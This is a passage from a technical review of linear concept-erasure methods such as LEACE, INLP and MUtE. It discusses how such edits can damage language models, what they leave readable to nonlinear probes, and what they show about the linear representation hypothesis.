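| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
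| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues took these results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. They also noted that SAL alone would have led them to overestimate its effect. LEACE may overestimate it too, especially in Pythia. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B scores 3.20, worse than the baseline's 2.66. A model that had lost only part of speech could still use word frequency, and probably the text's topic, to make predictions. To do worse than the baseline, the scrubbed model must be making confident but wrong predictions.

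The most likely explanation is that the edits pushed Pythia outside its ordinary range. The damage varies erratically with model size, which would be strange if it measured how much the models rely on grammar. The gap between LEACE and SAL also supports this explanation. Given the same vectors, both methods erase the same directions and differ only in where they put what remains, yet Pythia 12B's loss is 1.49 bits higher with SAL than with LEACE. Much of the damage can therefore depend on the form of the edit.

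A model that needs part of speech at every layer might break down without it, but after a breakdown the score can't be used to measure how heavily the model relied on it. The LLaMA results are easier to believe because all three models stay well below the baseline after LEACE. Even there, the rise from 0.62 to 1.96 in the 30B model is better read as a sign that the model relies on part of speech than as a measure of how much.

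Newer experiments have the same problem. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports LEACE experiments on Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, language models that take speech as input. Erasing text information reduced accuracy to between 0.0% and 0.3% on every task, while random erasure lowered Ultravox's accuracy by 4.0 points on news classification and 1.5 on a sentiment task. The paper concludes that the text directions are causally necessary. But the sentiment task has two classes, so guessing would get about half the answers right. A score near zero suggests that the models had stopped giving usable answers, which is different from losing the content of the speech.

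One way to check whether erasure has damaged the model in general is to give the edited model a task that shouldn't need the concept. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used concept scrubbing to remove syntax from models trained for translation and semantic parsing. Word-to-word translation, which needs little syntax, became only slightly worse, so general damage is a much less likely explanation for the drop in performance on the main tasks.

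### Tests on newer models

Null results avoid most of these problems, because collateral damage and a broken model would both tend to lower performance. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) studied systems that match images with text in many languages and do worse in languages with little training data. One possible cause was that the vectors encode the text's language. LEACE reduced a language classifier's accuracy from at least 99% to chance, but image-to-text retrieval changed by at most 1.5 points, no more than after random erasure. Linear information about language therefore probably doesn't cause the performance gap, but tests of nonlinear information were inconclusive.

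An improvement in behavior can also be misleading. Punglia and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B grade-school math problems in eleven languages while weakening language directions in its middle layers and strengthening them in its upper ones. Their most accurate setting raised the share of correct answers from 62.80% to 65.75%, which might suggest that language information had been interfering with the math. But the model also responded in the language of the question less often, down from 99.82% to 80.58%, and the share of responses that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.62% to 53.82%.

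The edit apparently made the model switch to languages in which it was better at math. Putting English worked examples and an English answer cue in the unedited model's prompt had a similar effect. Across nine other languages, accuracy rose by an average of 1.78 points, while the share of responses in the right language fell by an average of 64.71 points.

The most direct check is to compare an erasure estimate with an effect whose size is already known. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) did this in *LIBERTy* for classifiers that predict a disease from a patient's description of symptoms. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions from a specified list of symptoms. To find a symptom's true effect, they changed it, had GPT-4o rewrite the text with the other background details fixed, and recorded how the classifier's prediction changed. They then tried to estimate that effect with LEACE and with several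 methods that do not edit the model's vectors.

LEACE did poorly, with an average error of 0.65, where 0 is perfect. The best method, which finds similar texts that already have the desired symptom value, had an average error of 0.36. When Toker and colleagues compared pairs of changes to see which had the larger effect, LEACE's estimates agreed with the true order 46% of the time, compared with 75% for the best method and about 50% expected from random guessing. LEACE did better at identifying which symptoms mattered overall, and for one model, DeBERTa, it found two of the three most influential symptoms.

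Part of the error may occur because LEACE removes the distinction between having a symptom and not having it, whereas the reference test changes one value to the other. Correlated labels probably contribute too. The disease determines the symptoms in this dataset, so symptoms of the same disease tend to occur together, and erasing one is likely to remove some evidence for the others.

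## What linear erasure leaves behind, and what that says about linear representation

Researchers also use erasure to argue about how networks store concepts. Many assume that networks store them linearly, a claim known as the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and found that researchers use it for claims of very different strength.

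In the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent some features as directions. In the strong form, they represent all the features they use this way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the milder wording "all or the vast majority". For erasure, the weak form means that many concepts have a linear trace that a probe can read, and the strong form means that concepts have no other kind of trace. A clear counterexample refutes the claim about all features, but the weak form is much harder to refute, because a nonlinear concept in one model leaves open whether other concepts are linear.

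*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that networks represent features linearly from the claim that those features can be read linearly. Linear guardedness concerns only the second claim.

Successful erasure alone supports neither form of the hypothesis. LEACE can equalize the class means of any dataset. Even with randomly assigned labels, the class means of a finite sample nearly always differ slightly by chance, and LEACE would remove that difference. Evidence for a linear trace comes from a probe's accuracy on new inputs before erasure, while evidence about the strong form has to come from what remains after erasure.

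### Two illustrations: length and a circle

Suppose a network encodes a two-valued concept only in the length of its vectors, which is 1 for one value and 2 for the other. In both classes, the vectors point in every direction equally often. Both class means are then at the origin, so the covariance with the label is zero and LEACE returns every vector unchanged. The concept is linearly guarded, but it can still be read perfectly from a vector's length. Real networks can come close to this. Lee and colleagues cite work by Csordás and others on gated recurrent units, an older type of language network, which encode a token's position in concentric layers like those of an onion.

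Suppose a network places the seven weekdays at equal distances around a circle in a plane. A linear probe can read them with seven weight vectors, one pointing at each day, but no single direction separates them well. On the axis through Monday, Tuesday has the same coordinate as Sunday, Wednesday the same as Saturday, and Thursday the same as Friday. Other axes bring days from opposite sides of the circle close together. LEACE removes both dimensions of the plane and moves all seven days to its center, so the erasure is complete even though no single direction represented the weekday.

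This second case also has a counterpart in real language models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported circular representations of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic, like working out which day comes two days after Monday.

That work suggested that points between two days represent the times between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and found seven separate states arranged in a circle. Adding a clock time to a prompt moved a weekday's vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the vector along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation with clock time lay outside the weekday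 plane, so erasing the weekday from these vectors should leave the time of day mostly intact.

Lee and colleagues count the weekday circle as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, because no single direction represents the days. Under a looser definition that allows linear subspaces, the plane containing the circle would count as linear. LEACE gives the same result under either definition, so it can't settle the disagreement.

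The result of erasure also depends on which labels the researcher chooses. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black from white stones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. A stone's color depends on whose stone it is and whose turn it is, and the two combine nonlinearly. A researcher who used LEACE to erase color could therefore leave the board almost fully readable.

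### What the number of directions measures

INLP needed many rounds to remove gender, and "Null It Out", the paper that introduced it, concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions. LEACE prevents linear classifiers from predicting a two-valued concept by removing one direction, but this count doesn't measure the same thing as INLP's.

The number of dimensions LEACE removes depends only on how many dimensions the differences between class means span. With two classes, that is at most one, however the network stores the concept.

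The number of rounds INLP needs depends heavily on noise, because its classifiers favor the less noisy coordinates. Suppose a network stores a concept by shifting 100 uncorrelated coordinates by the same amount. INLP finishes in one round if all the coordinates are equally noisy, but it needs 100 rounds if each has a different variance, even with ideal classifiers.

A long INLP run shows that many directions predict gender, but not that the network has many separate gender features. Counting directions also leaves out nonlinear information and doesn't identify which directions later layers use.

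### When later layers recover the concept

If a network restores a concept after linear erasure, that might suggest it also stored the concept nonlinearly. The original amnesic probing experiments on BERT tested for this recovery. They used INLP to remove coarse part of speech from one layer, ran the remaining layers as usual, and trained new probes to predict part of speech from each of them. After erasure in any of the first seven layers, the probes' accuracy was 5.72 to 12.69 points below normal. After erasure in the second part of the network, it was 16.57 to 46.39 points below normal.

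One explanation is that the early layers held a nonlinear copy of part of speech, which later layers turned back into a linear one. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, consider it natural to expect some nonlinear encoding because networks are highly nonlinear. They expect it particularly in early and intermediate layers, since a classifier needs its classes to be linearly separable only in the last layer.

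But later layers could also have recomputed part of speech from other information. If an erased vector still identifies the word as "the", a later layer can work out that it is a determiner. BERT also combines information from neighboring words, so a later layer can work out that a word between "the" and "barked" is probably a noun. Either process would restore part of speech even if the early layers had encoded it only linearly.

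The test was also run with the word hidden from BERT, so only the context could supply its part of speech. After erasure in the second layer, probes on later layers scored between 32.7% and 42.1%, while always guessing the most common tag would score about 32%. Context restored very little, so the word's own identity is the more likely source of the recovery in the main test, unless the erasure had also damaged the context.

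Training a nonlinear probe directly on the erased vectors gives clearer evidence, because no later layer can add information. After INLP, such a probe predicted gender from word embeddings with 85% accuracy, which shows that some information about gender survived in nonlinear form.

A concept can also survive an edit by spreading to other positions. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied this in image classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as a water background in a picture of a bird. They paired each image with a copy that lacked the cue. At each layer, they replaced the vectors at the cue's location with those from the copy and measured how far the prediction moved toward the copy's prediction.

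In 86% to 93% of cases, the replacement stopped having much effect from some layer onward. This happened at a median depth of 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the dataset and model. By then, the cue's influence had usually started spreading to other locations. Wang and Lu did not use INLP or LEACE, and their results don't show whether the cue was linear. They do show that the network may still be using the concept when a late edit at one location has no effect.

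### How a guarded concept leaks through a classifier's labels

A guarded concept can even reappear in the output of a linear classifier with more than two labels. In the earlier example with four quadrants, diagonally opposite quadrants share a value of the concept. A four-label classifier with the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) gives its highest score to the quadrant that contains the point, so its predicted label reveals the concept.

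The four scores are linear functions of the guarded vector, so a linear classifier can't recover the concept from them. But choosing the highest score is nonlinear. A second linear classifier that receives only the chosen label can recover the concept exactly by giving the first and third labels a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of −1. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the same construction works whenever linear boundaries divide the guarded data into regions that each contain a single value of the concept.

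They then used RLACE to remove gender from BERT vectors of biographies and tested how much information about gender could still leak in practice. They trained two classifiers together, one to assign each biography a label and the other to predict gender from that label. With four to eight labels, the pair recovered almost all the information about gender.

This is a worst case, since the first classifier was built only to reveal gender. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to distinguish two professions, the predictions revealed much less. Still, a language model chooses among tens of thousands of words, so guarding its last layer doesn't guarantee that its word choice is independent of the concept, contrary to what early work on amnesic probing assumed.

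### Changing a concept instead of removing it

A counterfactual intervention changes a concept's value, for example from singular to plural. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with erasure on subject–verb agreement in BERT. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb must agree with "boy", not the nearer noun "keys". They edited the subject's number in the vector at the blank, then checked the result with separately trained probes.

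Completeness measures how closely the probe's output matches the goal of the edit. After erasure the goal is equal probabilities for singular and plural, and after a counterfactual edit it is a probability of 1 for the new value. Selectivity measures how little the edit changes the probe's output for the nearer noun. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. The table gives each method's scores in the last layer, at its most reliable setting.

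| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | linear counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | nonlinear counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

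AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP. After removing the components along their directions, it adds components that place the vector on the desired side of each classifier's boundary. The three nonlinear methods train a small neural network as a probe. They then follow the probe's gradient to change the vector, within a fixed distance, until the probe predicts the new value.

INLP's low completeness of 0.33 means that the probe gave its preferred answer an average probability of about 83%. The score would be the same if those answers were random, so it does not show that two thirds of the information survived. Canby and colleagues point out that their probes never saw erased vectors during training. They also note that every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural, so an erased vector corresponds to no real input. A plural vector does correspond to a real input, which may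 explain why the probes handled counterfactual edits so much better.

This makes the score a poor measure of guardedness, which concerns classifiers trained after erasure. It is more relevant to amnesic probing, because BERT's later layers, like the probes, were not trained on erased vectors. If those layers treat an erased vector as clearly singular or plural, the experiment does not show how BERT behaves without the concept.

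AlterRep also had a much clearer effect on behavior. BERT originally chose the correct verb form 98.62% of the time, and at most settings AlterRep made it choose the wrong form almost every time. This reversal is stronger evidence that BERT uses grammatical number than a general drop in accuracy would be, because damage to other information could also lower accuracy.

Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE. INLP removed 8 dimensions at its most reliable setting and RLACE removed 33, whereas LEACE would remove one. LEACE's smaller edit might score better, but the resulting vectors would still not correspond to any real sentence.

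All three nonlinear methods were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, but AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that grammatical number may be represented more linearly in later layers, but they say their results neither confirm nor refute the linear representation hypothesis. The experiment covered only one model and one grammatical property, and a nonlinear edit can work better simply because it adapts to each vector. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that evidence of linearity from the last layer applies to earlier layers.

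### Erasing nonlinear information

More recent methods also try to stop nonlinear classifiers from reading a concept, and their tests show how much LEACE leaves behind. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tested erasure of sycophancy, gender and the safety of a response in 13 language models, giving 39 combinations of model and concept. After LEACE, a new neural network trained to read the concept was still, on average, 18.6 points more accurate than always guessing the most common class. After INLP, it was 13.6 points more accurate.

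Applying LEACE and also reducing the main differences in covariance between the classes lowered this to 8.9 points. About half of what LEACE left therefore seems to depend on how the classes spread out, which also distinguishes the classes in the length example. The amount left varied by concept. Avitan and colleagues consider linear methods sufficient for sycophancy, but gender was much harder to remove without damaging information about profession. Some of the leftover gender signal may come from profession, since a classifier can use it to guess gender even if the network has no nonlinear code for gender.

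The paper's own method, MANCE, repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each vector in a direction that makes the concept harder to read. It moves vectors only along directions in which similar, unedited vectors vary, so that the result still resembles a normal vector. The strongest version, which starts with LEACE and the covariance step, brought the average down to 0.0 points when it was allowed to reduce accuracy on a second concept by up to 10 points. With a limit of one point, the average was 1.6, but only 33 of the 39 combinations stayed within the limit. A similar method without the restriction on movement left 6 to 10 points, which is good evidence that the restriction helps. MANCE has no guarantee like LEACE's, and a different classifier might still find the concept.

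Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to match the classes' whole distributions, not just their means. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that minimizes a measure of the distance between the distributions. Because this edit is still linear, it can defeat nonlinear classifiers only by removing enough dimensions. This works if the concept lies in a limited subspace, as the weekday circle does. It would fail in the length example, where the vectors of one class remain longer on average in whatever dimensions are left.

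*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) combines erasure with counterfactual edits. It learns a separate reversible map for each value of the concept, and each map turns its class into roughly the same bell-shaped distribution. A classifier decides which map to apply to a new vector. Applying the first class's map and then the reverse of the second's turns a vector from the first class into a counterfactual member of the second.

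After MUtE erased gender from BERT vectors of biographies, nonlinear probes predicted gender no better than always guessing the majority class. The gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.164 to 0.091, but accuracy at predicting professions also fell, from 80.0% to 70.2%. KRaM, an earlier nonlinear eraser, reduced the gap further, to 0.056, but lowered accuracy to 51.2%.

Saillenfest also changed the gender in vectors of 628 short biographies and decoded the results into text. With MUtE, 85% of the gendered words matched the new gender, compared with 46% after adding the difference between the class means. A linear approximation of MUtE's edit reached 92%. A linear edit can therefore change gender in these vectors quite thoroughly, even though a nonlinear classifier can often still detect gender after linear erasure.

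MUtE and its linear approximation both changed more than gender. In one biography, MUtE changed "he" to "she" but also moved a college from Pennsylvania to South Carolina. On a 100-point measure of overlap with correctly rewritten biographies, MUtE scored 33 and its linear approximation scored 31. Text decoded from the vectors of the correctly rewritten biographies scored 79, so most of the loss came from the edits, not the decoder.
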